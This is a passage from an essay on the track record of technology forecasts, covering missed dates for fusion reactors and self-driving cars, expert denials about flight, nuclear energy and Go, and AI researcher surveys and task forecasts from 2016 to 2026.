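In October 2014 Lockheed Martin (2014) said it could develop and deploy a compact fusion reactor "in as little as ten years". The company expected to design, build and test each version in under a year and to have a prototype in five years. Tom McGuire, who led the project, said that a test device had held a stable plasma on more than 200 runs, but Physics Today's *Lockheed Martin looking for compact fusion reactor partners* (2014) noted that he gave no details of the measurements. The company has shown neither the prototype, which was due in 2019, nor a deployed reactor. The prototype is the clearer miss, because "as little as" made 2024 only the earliest possible date for deployment.

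Several newer companies have missed dates too. In early 2019 the head of TAE Technologies expected to commercialise its reactor within about five years. General Fusion announced in 2021 that a demonstration machine in England would be operating in 2025, but did not build it. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned that by 2025 its SPARC tokamak would produce more energy than its heating supplied. In 2025 the company was still assembling the machine and had moved the date to 2027. Helion expected its Polaris machine to demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but only finished building it around the end of that year.

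These companies have some reasons for confidence that ERDA lacked. New superconducting magnets produce much stronger fields, so a smaller and cheaper tokamak might perform as well as a huge one. Commonwealth has also raised nearly $3 billion, so if it fails, lack of money will be a weaker excuse than it was for ERDA. Still, as of October 2026 no fusion machine was known to have produced net electricity.

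Commonwealth says its first power station, in Virginia, will open in the early 2030s. Helion's next date is sooner and easier to check. In 2023 it agreed to start supplying Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant in 2028.

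## Self-driving cars since 2012

People in more than a dozen American cities can now pay for a ride in a driverless car, whereas no one can yet buy electricity from a fusion plant. Most of the companies that promised driverless cars were late or gave up, and several had promised much more than rides.

On 25 September 2012, at Google's headquarters, California's governor signed a law that opened the state's roads to self-driving cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made two forecasts that day. *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reported that he expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade. The Mountain View Voice (2012) quoted a bolder prediction, that "you can count on one hand the number of years" until people could experience the technology. Neither forecast specified which roads the cars would handle or who would own them.

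### The promises and their dates

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road. At level 4, it drives without a person's help, but only in set conditions, such as one city in reasonable weather. ITS International (2016) describes this as one level below full automation. At level 5, which is full automation, the car can drive anywhere a person could. The promise of self-driving cars can be read narrowly, as driverless rides for passengers in some cities, which requires level 4, or broadly, as privately owned cars that can drive themselves on any road in any weather, which requires level 5.

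Google's next forecasts were about as vague as Brin's. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran its self-driving project, told reporters that he hoped his twelve-year-old son would never need a driver's licence. Fortune (2015) took this to mean that a car would be on sale in about four years. A year later, Google hoped to commercialise the technology by 2020, according to Fortune (2016).

The carmakers were more specific. Ford (2016) planned to put a "high-volume" level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals into a ride-hailing service in 2021. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that sales to consumers would come later. General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that it would launch fleets of robotaxis, or driverless taxis, in several dense cities in 2019, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019*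 (2017).

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made the most forecasts. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* lists about ten from 2013 to 2019. In December 2015 Musk thought complete autonomy was about two years away, and in April 2017 he thought drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. In November 2018 he expected full self-driving the next year. In April 2019 he was "very confident" about 2020 and said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road that year.

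| Forecast | Due | What happened | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012: people can experience the technology | September 2017 | Waymo, formerly Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 | 3 years late |
| Brin, same day: commercially available | September 2022 | Waymo's Phoenix service, as above | Kept |
| Urmson, 2015: a car on sale | About 2019 | No such car on sale, but rides in Phoenix, as above | 1 year late |
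| Musk, December 2015: complete autonomy | About December 2017 | Tesla owners still have to watch the road. Tesla ran its first taxis without a safety monitor in January 2026 | 8 years late |
| Ford, August 2016: high-volume ride-hailing car | 2021 | Ford never launched it, and closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 | Not kept |
| Google, October 2016: hoped for a commercial launch | 2020 | Waymo's Phoenix service, as above | Kept |
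| GM, November 2017: fleets in several dense cities | 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise charged for driverless rides in San Francisco from June 2022. GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 | 2½ years late, then withdrawn |
| Musk, April 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Several hundred by October 2026 | 5 years late, with far fewer cars |

The first entry is arguably too harsh on Brin. Waymo began giving rides to selected Phoenix families in April 2017, with an employee at the wheel, and those families could fairly say they had experienced the technology.

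None of these forecasts has come true on the broad reading, because nobody sells a car that can drive itself anywhere without supervision. That reading is unfair to Ford, which promised only a ride-hailing service, and to Musk's 2019 robotaxi forecast, since he said the cars would not have regulators' approval everywhere. It best fits Musk's forecast of "complete autonomy", and also Urmson's forecast if he meant a car for sale. Fortune reported in 2015 that most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away. They were too pessimistic about taxis by at least five years, but so far they have been right about a car that people can buy.

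GM's forecast was conditional, like the American government's 1976 fusion schedules. According to SupplyChainBrain, GM's president, Dan Ammann, said the company would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on the current rate of change". Fortune (2017) reported that safety would determine when GM removed the driver. Unlike the fusion planners, who did not control their budgets, Ammann made his date depend on how quickly his own engineers would improve the car, which was what investors needed him to forecast.

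### Why the last failures take so long

In his first forecast, in 2013, Musk said a Tesla should be able to drive itself for 90 percent of miles within three years. Even if he had been right, the car would have needed a driver. Brin hoped self-driving cars would carry people who were blind, elderly or drunk, but a car can't carry them alone if someone has to take over on one mile in ten, or even one in a thousand. A taxi company would also save nothing, because it would still have to pay the driver.

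Dmitri Dolgov, a leader of Google's project, told Fortune in 2016 that his team had solved the first 90 percent of the problem within two years and had spent most of its time since on the last 10 percent, which included finding a way through construction zones, understanding cyclists' hand signals and reacting to emergency vehicles. These situations are uncommon and differ from one another, so teaching a car to handle one may not help it with the next. Bar-Hillel had similarly warned in 1960 that the last part of machine translation would be the hardest.

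Suppose a car makes a mistake once per 1,000 miles that would cause a crash if nobody took over. Its builders want to reduce this to once per million miles, and each tenfold cut costs them the same effort. The number of cuts they still have to make is

log₁₀(1,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = 3,

which take the car to one mistake per 10,000 miles, then one per 100,000, then one per million. If the car originally made a mistake every mile, they have already made three cuts and eliminated 99.9 percent of the mistakes. But they have done only half the work. If each cut takes eighteen months, they need another four and a half years, though a visitor who took a few rides would probably think the car was finished.

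The rates and times in the example are invented, but the gap is realistic. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic. Even with perfect information about traffic lights and the objects around it, the software crashed about once every 240 miles. This was roughly 2,000 times the crash rate of an average human driver, so the software would need a little over three tenfold reductions to reach the human rate.

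Assuming equal effort may be too optimistic, because engineers have to find a problem before they can fix it. To see ten mistakes, they must drive about 10,000 miles if the cars make one every 1,000 miles, and about ten million if they make one every million. Google's dozen cars had driven a little over 300,000 miles by September 2012, so at one mistake per million miles they would probably not have made any. Simulators reduce the driving needed, but only to the extent that simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

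Google also pointed out in 2012 that its cars had driven those miles without an accident. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Americans have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one about every 480,000 miles. A human driver could easily have gone as far without a crash, and Google's cars had people ready to take over.

Mistakes that are rare per mile can happen every day in a large fleet. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025. Waymo reports about 263 million for the same areas by the end of June 2026. The cars therefore averaged about half a million miles a day in the first half of 2026. At one serious mistake per 1,000 miles, they would have made about 500 a day.

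### What disengagement reports left out

The 2012 California law required a licensed driver behind the wheel during tests. The state later made companies report each year how often the driver took control or the software disengaged. People used these "disengagements" to rank the companies, but the rates were a poor guide to how much work remained.

A company could lower its disengagement rate by choosing easier roads. Driving the same quiet suburban loop all year would produce fewer disengagements than driving in city traffic, where its engineers would learn more. A nervous test driver would also take over more often than a relaxed one, and nobody could be sure what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

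Companies also counted different things. Brin said in 2012 that Google's cars had driven about 50,000 miles without a "safety critical" intervention, but people had helped them in certain situations. For example, the software still made the driver take over in construction zones. For 2018, Waymo reported a disengagement about every 11,000 miles. The cars had certainly improved by then, even though this figure is much lower.

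Even a consistent count of how often the driver took over could be misleading. Engineers could halve it by fixing one common, harmless fault, such as hesitating at a junction, while leaving all the rare and dangerous ones. Before removing the driver, a company needed to know how often the car would crash without one, which the count did not measure.

### Driverless rides in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek expected it to reach a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate, but it reached 500,000 in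 March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Extending a trend can therefore predict a milestone too early even when the technology is succeeding.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, its busiest month there. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) takes this figure from the state regulator's data and also reports that nearly half the miles Waymo drove were without a passenger. The service is a working product but is far from wide adoption. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips worldwide in 2025, more than 500 times Waymo's rate in March.

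Waymo compared its crash record over more than 270 million driverless miles with what human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same cities. It found 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had 55 fewer of these serious crashes, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo stands to gain from these figures, but other evidence supports them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury. The reduction in injury crashes has also held up as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison by Kusano and colleagues that found an 80 percent reduction over the first 7.1 million miles.

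There is much less evidence about deaths. American drivers have between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had only three or four over the distance Waymo has covered. With numbers that small, chance could greatly affect the comparison.

Quartz (2026) also reported that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The traffic on those roads is not prepared in advance, so this is a much harder test than the 1954 translation demonstration. Waymo keeps extending its boundaries, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an extension in October. But Waymo still chooses where the cars go, so its results are not evidence that they could handle an unmapped mountain road in a snowstorm. Even inside the boundaries, the cars sometimes get stuck and police or firefighters in San Francisco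 have to deal with them. Federal investigators have also been looking into how the cars behave around school buses.

Tesla's service is smaller. ARY News' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported in June that Tesla had about 50 vehicles in the city, compared with more than 250 for Waymo, and that customers sometimes waited over half an hour. Tesla has since added many more cars in Texas and opened in Florida, but Tesla owners still have to supervise their own cars.

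### The verdicts of 2020

By the end of 2020, anyone who thought self-driving cars had failed could cite plenty of evidence. GM had missed its target date, Tesla had no robotaxis, and Uber sold its self-driving division that December. Funk and Smith were right when they wrote in 2021 that the companies had missed their target dates.

Some people went further and predicted that driverless cars would not work for decades. On the narrow reading, they were wrong. Waymo had opened its Phoenix service two months before Uber's sale. The mistake was easy to miss for a while because Waymo was still giving only 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, but by March 2026 it was selling rides in ten cities. On the broad reading, anyone who doubted in 2020 that people would soon own cars that could drive themselves anywhere has been right so far.

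Missed dates were good evidence that the companies could not predict their own progress, but much weaker evidence that progress had stopped. A company would miss its deadline whether its car needed two more tenfold cuts in its failure rate or could never improve. Ford closed Argo AI in 2022 and GM left the robotaxi business in 2024, but Waymo was so far ahead that either company may have been right to leave even if the technology was still improving.

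## Experts who said "never" or "not for many years": flight, nuclear energy and Go

People who dismissed driverless taxis in 2020 expected too little, the opposite of the companies' mistake. Experts had also expected too little of flight, nuclear energy and the board game Go, sometimes only a year or two before they were proved wrong. But several of the famous statements were more cautious than later retellings suggest.

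### Flight

Simon Newcomb, probably the best-known astronomer in the United States, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in McClure's magazine in September 1901. He declined to answer yes or no, but argued that a machine able to carry even one man would need "some new metal or some new force". He thought the first successful flyer made with existing materials would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

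Newcomb's main argument was geometrical. If an inventor copies a flying machine at twice the size in every dimension, the copy has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. Newcomb concluded that small machines have the advantage, and pointed out that no flying animal is larger than the condor.

The geometry is correct, but lift depends on speed as well as area:

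lift ∝ wing area × speed².

The larger machine can therefore support itself by flying about 41 percent faster, since 1.41² is about 2. It then needs roughly eleven times the power (8 × 1.41) from an engine only eight times as heavy. Newcomb had found a real difficulty, but he assumed steam engines. A better engine would solve it, and carmakers were already building light petrol engines.

He also imagined the wing as a single plate. His ideal metal would form a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Aluminium is slightly too heavy for this and far too flexible. The Wright brothers instead stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced two wings against each other with struts and wires.

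Newcomb could have known most of this. Octave Chanute, an engineer and bridge builder, tested a glider with braced double wings in 1896. That year Samuel Langley, another astronomer in Washington, flew a steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile.

*The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary, reported that Newcomb repeated the argument about size in another magazine, the Independent, in October 1903. In a passage from that article reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), Newcomb also objected that only speed keeps an aeroplane up, and asked of the pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?" Glider pilots had for years landed gently by tilting the wing up near the ground, which gave them enough lift at a lower speed. Yet according to TodayInSci, a collection of quotations, Newcomb also wrote that the twentieth century would "quite likely" find natural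 forces to carry people between continents faster than a bird.

Simon Newcomb's boldest claim was that he had as good as proved that "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could not make a practicable machine for flying long distances. The Wrights refuted this in October 1905, when they flew 24 miles using only known materials. Their first powered flight, on 17 December 1903, had covered 120 feet, which was too short to disprove a claim about long distances. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted the claim against Newcomb in 1911, two years after his death.

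On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac, The New York Times printed the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The writer supposed that a wingless bird might need ten thousand years to evolve flight, and guessed that mathematicians and mechanics would need "from one million to ten million years". The guess had no engineering behind it and reads more like a joke at Langley's expense, although IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* treats it as a forecast. On 10 December a second editorial, quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), urged Langley to stop wasting his time and money. That was better advice, since his machine had just crashed again and he never got it to fly.

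Wilbur Wright's forecast is harder to dismiss, because he knew more about flying than almost anyone. TodayInSci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* includes his confession, from a 1908 speech, that in 1901 he told his brother Orville "that man would not fly for fifty years". The remark was private, and Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur had written to Chanute in May 1900 that he believed flight was possible, so in 1901 he probably still thought so but had lost hope of seeing it soon.

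Wilbur had reason to be discouraged, because the brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 model wings and worked out better figures, and their 1902 glider flew well. Wilbur had not foreseen that a few weeks of measurement would remove one of the main obstacles, and nobody else had the measurements needed to tell him so.

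Outsiders had less excuse for overlooking the Wright brothers altogether. Dayton History Books, a local history site, says a French army captain learned of their 1900 experiments from an article by Wilbur in a German magazine in 1901. But Lienhard, who studies invention at the University of Houston, found that an aeronautics journal's account of the field in early 1903 did not mention them.

### Nuclear energy

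Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next day's Times, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that people who hoped to get power by transforming atoms were "talking moonshine".

He had been discussing experiments by his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who fired protons at lithium. A proton carried perhaps half a million electronvolts (a small unit of energy), and a lithium nucleus released about 17 million when it split. *Experiments with Atoms*, a newspaper report from May 1932, announced that the two men had got out more energy than they put in. That was true of a single hit, but nearly all the protons missed. If one in 100 million hits, the energy returned for each unit spent is

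17 ÷ (0.5 × 100,000,000) ≈ 0.0000003.

Rutherford was therefore right about proton beams. The Times also reported him saying "in these processes" and "on the average", which suggests that he meant only such beams. But the sentence about moonshine, at least as reported, covers every way of transforming atoms, and readers understood it that way. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in Nature, called all such hopes "the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, said that experiments had disproved them.

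Backreaction also summarises a paper by the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise says he feared that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a sincere forecast and should not count as a failed one. But Rutherford had a good technical reason to say much the same thing, so the remark is weak evidence of a hidden motive.

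Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was irritated by the Times report. That autumn he thought of a way round the problem using neutrons, which have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium, without anyone having to aim a beam at each atom.

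Szilard patented the idea but did not know which element would work, because fission had not yet been discovered. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Other physicists soon found that the nucleus released neutrons as it split. On 2 December 1942, nine years after the moonshine remark, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor. It was only a demonstration, and no reactor generated useful electricity until 1951.

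In 1933 nobody could have known about fission, but any nuclear physicist could have thought of a chain reaction. Campbell's *Rutherford Mythology* points out that Rutherford had predicted the neutron in 1920 and said it would easily enter nuclei. The clues to fission came in 1934, when Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously. In April 1936 a headline in Science News still read *Vast Power from Atoms Hopeless for Industrial Uses*.

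### Go

In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom named Monte Carlo tree search, a method in which a program plays many partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often. In March 2014 his program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda at Go with a head start of four stones. That spring a writer for Wired asked Coulom when a program would win without a head start. He thought it would take maybe ten years, and added that he did not like making predictions.

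He did not explain the figure, but it fits Crazy Stone's rate of improvement. Between January 2012 and March 2014 the program's rating on a Go server rose by one rank, which is worth about one stone. At that pace it would have needed almost nine years to make up four stones.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Coulom had predicted that this would take ten years, but it took less than two. Eight days after Lee's last game, Zen, one of the strongest programs before AlphaGo, beat another professional, but with a three-stone head start. A single game is weak evidence, but the older programs seem to have been improving about as slowly as Coulom expected.

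AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. One network learned from the games of strong human players and picked out moves worth examining. Another learned from games AlphaGo had played against itself and estimated who was winning. Coulom had not foreseen that a network could learn to judge a Go position so well.

He could hardly have known this in the spring of 2014, though neural networks had already transformed image recognition. By that December two research groups had published networks that predicted experts' moves, one of them correctly 55 percent of the time. Aja Huang, Coulom's former student, who had joined DeepMind, helped create that network. A specialist who read those papers had good reason to shorten the estimate. The public could have learned more a year later, but DeepMind kept the match with Fan Hui secret until 27 January 2016.

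### Breakthroughs without warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the first two of these cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. In his view, an expert who says "fifty years" often means she cannot see how to do it, and she may feel the same two years before somebody succeeds. He added that progress depends on the researchers who know most, so a typical researcher's ignorance is weak evidence that success is far off. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who wait for a clear sign will not act "until it's too late to help much".

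Yudkowsky argued that saying flight was decades away had felt the same to people whether they were right or wrong. He granted that some had said it when flight really was decades away, and he did not conclude that human-level AI was close.

One of his examples is that in 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. The story comes from Szilard, who remembered Fermi calling a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when another physicist asked what that meant, putting it at ten percent. One miss at that level of confidence proves little, and the same applies to Cockcroft's 90 percent confidence about ZETA.

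A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The average wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If a technology worked like this, with one roll a year, a forecaster could correctly say "twenty years on average" every year until it arrived. But the chance of success within five years would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent,

so she could not also say "certainly not in the next five".

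The comparison to a die fits the outsiders' position better than the insiders'. Fermi's team measured how close each trial pile of uranium and graphite came to a chain reaction, so they could see success approaching for months. Yudkowsky accepted that Fermi no longer had doubts by then, and that forecasts one or two years ahead are sometimes possible.

The obvious objection to these examples is selection bias. People remember Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away because he flew two years later, and they forget the many times someone said "not for decades" and nothing happened. In a 2017 MetaFilter thread about the essay, one reader objected that AI, by contrast, had been "ten years away" for longer than he had been alive.

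How much this reply damages the argument depends on which of two probabilities is at issue:

P(experts say "decades" | a breakthrough is near)

P(a breakthrough is near | experts say "decades").

The famous cases are evidence that experts can be very likely to call a technology distant when it is about to arrive, which is most of what Yudkowsky claimed. They provide almost no evidence about how likely a technology is to arrive soon when experts call it distant, which a reader needs to know to judge whether AI is near. If experts call 100 technologies decades away and three arrive within five years, that second probability is 3 percent, however memorable the three cases are.

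Selection also affects the first probability, because breakthroughs that experts expected make duller stories. The 1969 moon landing met a deadline that President Kennedy had set eight years earlier, and nobody cites it as an example of experts failing to foresee a breakthrough. Forecasters have also underestimated AI several times since 2022, but those cases need to be counted together with the overestimates.

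### Denials that were right

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines, and no one has ever built one that works. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and the physicists who doubted them have also been right so far.

Newcomb's 1901 article contains several more negative judgments. He cited the proof that classical geometry cannot construct a square equal in area to a given circle. He sided with the scientists who had called it absurd to make rain by setting off explosives over Texas, an experiment Congress had paid for. He also doubted that airships, which float like balloons, would ever carry passengers and freight "under ordinary conditions", because they would need a thousand times the bulk of a train with the same load. Zeppelins carried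 passengers for some years, but airships never became an ordinary means of transport.

The denials of perpetual motion and squaring the circle are the safest, because the arguments behind them cover every permitted method. Rutherford's calculation covered only beams of particles, and Newcomb's covered only enlarged copies of one machine. Both become wrong when extended to all methods. Bar-Hillel overextended his own argument in this way when he ruled out every "imaginable" translation program. But a denial can still have value without a proof that covers every method. The scientists who dismissed the Texas rainmakers had no such proof, and they were right.

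Yudkowsky described another denial that later proved correct. At a conference he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one chose a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and a program has to work out what "it" means. The best programs were then scoring 50 to 60 percent. Two years later they were still below 80, but by the middle of 2019 one had reached 90.

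## AI forecasts with stated probabilities, 2016 to 2026

The researcher who picked Winograd schemas named a test, a score and a two-year period, so anyone could check the forecast afterward. Only the researcher's confidence was vague, because "very confident" could mean 80 percent or 99 percent. Since 2016, several thousand AI researchers and forecasters have also stated their confidence as a probability.

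When a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, other people can score her. One common measure, the Brier score, is

(*p* − *x*)²,

where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 percent gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50 percent to everything always gets 0.25. Exaggerating does not pay. If she believes the chance is *q* but says *p*, she should expect an average score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

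Nobody can score Dostert's 1954 forecast this way, because he gave neither a clear test nor a probability. Even if critics agree that it failed, his "may well be" would score 0.25 if he meant an even chance and 0.81 if he meant 90 percent. The computer scientists polled in 1972 also gave no probabilities, because they were asked for dates but not for their confidence in them.

### The AI Impacts surveys

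In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues surveyed 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About a fifth answered, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The team asked some of the researchers when there would be a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to outdo human workers at every task. It asked others about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

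AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results and compares them with those of 2022. The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures.

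| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

These answers do not fit the "moving horizon" account. If respondents had named the same distance each time, the HLMI date would have moved eight years later between 2016 and 2024, but it moved 19 years earlier. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the same year, their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents already expected most of those tasks in less than ten years, so the dates had less room to move, but respondents may also have revised their general impression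 of AI more than their view of any particular skill.

The gap between the two 50 percent dates in each row is harder to explain. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet respondents put the date for occupations 56 to 104 years after the date for tasks. The researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why. The wording may have contributed, since only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question first had them think about four specific occupations, including truck driver and surgeon. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or allowed time for employers to adopt the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption.

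A subtler change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents were given a probability and named the year by which HLMI would be that likely to have arrived. The other half were given a number of years and estimated the probability that HLMI would arrive within that time. The two versions should produce the same answer, but in 2023 the forecast for a 50 percent chance was 17 years away with the first and 34 years away with the second. The researchers averaged the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

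Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50 percent as the forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so a different analyst could get a different date from the same answers.

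Earlier surveys used other definitions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that experts surveyed by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave a median of 2040, but for a machine that only had to do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents. Their date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

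The forecasts also depend on who answers. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Only 10 percent of the people invited answered in 2024, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less. Sarma and colleagues worry instead that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, so it is hard to say which way the sample leans.

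None of the 50 percent dates has arrived, so nobody can yet tell whether they were too early or too late. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025, and it did not. Their Brier score for that forecast is an excellent 0.01, but any forecast that gives a 10 percent chance to something that does not happen gets the same score.

### Task forecasts that have come due

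The dates for particular tasks are more useful because some of them have passed. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander graded the forecasts for the 32 tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the 2016 respondents had been too early on six and too late on another six. Only one miss fell outside the range they were 90 percent sure of. In that case, they had been almost certain that a program would by then beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

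Alexander was most impressed that the researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it did. But the 2016 paper gives 2026 for essays, probably because it averaged the researchers' probability curves, while Alexander used their median answer. Whether their forecast was exactly right or three years too late therefore depends on how their answers are combined.

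The 2022 respondents seem to have done far worse. By early 2023, AI had achieved nine tasks before their predicted dates and none after, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90 percent range. The respondents predicted that AI would play poker at World Series level in 2027, but a program had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, performed five tasks that they had predicted were four to ten years away.

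This comparison is unfair to the respondents in one respect. A milestone forecast for 2027 may be reached in 2023, which shows that the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2027. Alexander graded the 2022 answers after about a year, when almost the only mistakes he could find were forecasts that were too late. The respondents also expected programs to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2024 and the best players of the strategy game StarCraft by 2025. No program is known to have done either, so at least these two forecasts were probably too early. Still, the respondents were wrong about poker and the five ChatGPT tasks.

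The 2022 group did much better on mathematics than the 2016 group. The 2016 group expected a program to match the best students in the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, in 2051, while the 2022 group expected this in 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90. That made the Putnam forecast the worst error in the 2016 list and one of the best answers in the 2022 list, though neither was clear in 2023.

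The 2023 respondents were less optimistic about harder mathematics. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a $1 million reward, by about 2050, 27 years later. If mathematicians accept an AI solution to one of these problems before 2030, the forecast will have been more than twenty years too late.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI forecasting, reported that games and robotics had generally progressed more slowly than the experts expected in 2016, and language and programming more quickly. The same experts expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but no robot does. They were therefore wrong about which tasks were hard, even where their errors cancelled out.

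### Betting on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks are good subjects for forecasts because the forecasts can be checked against the actual scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, predicted the best scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

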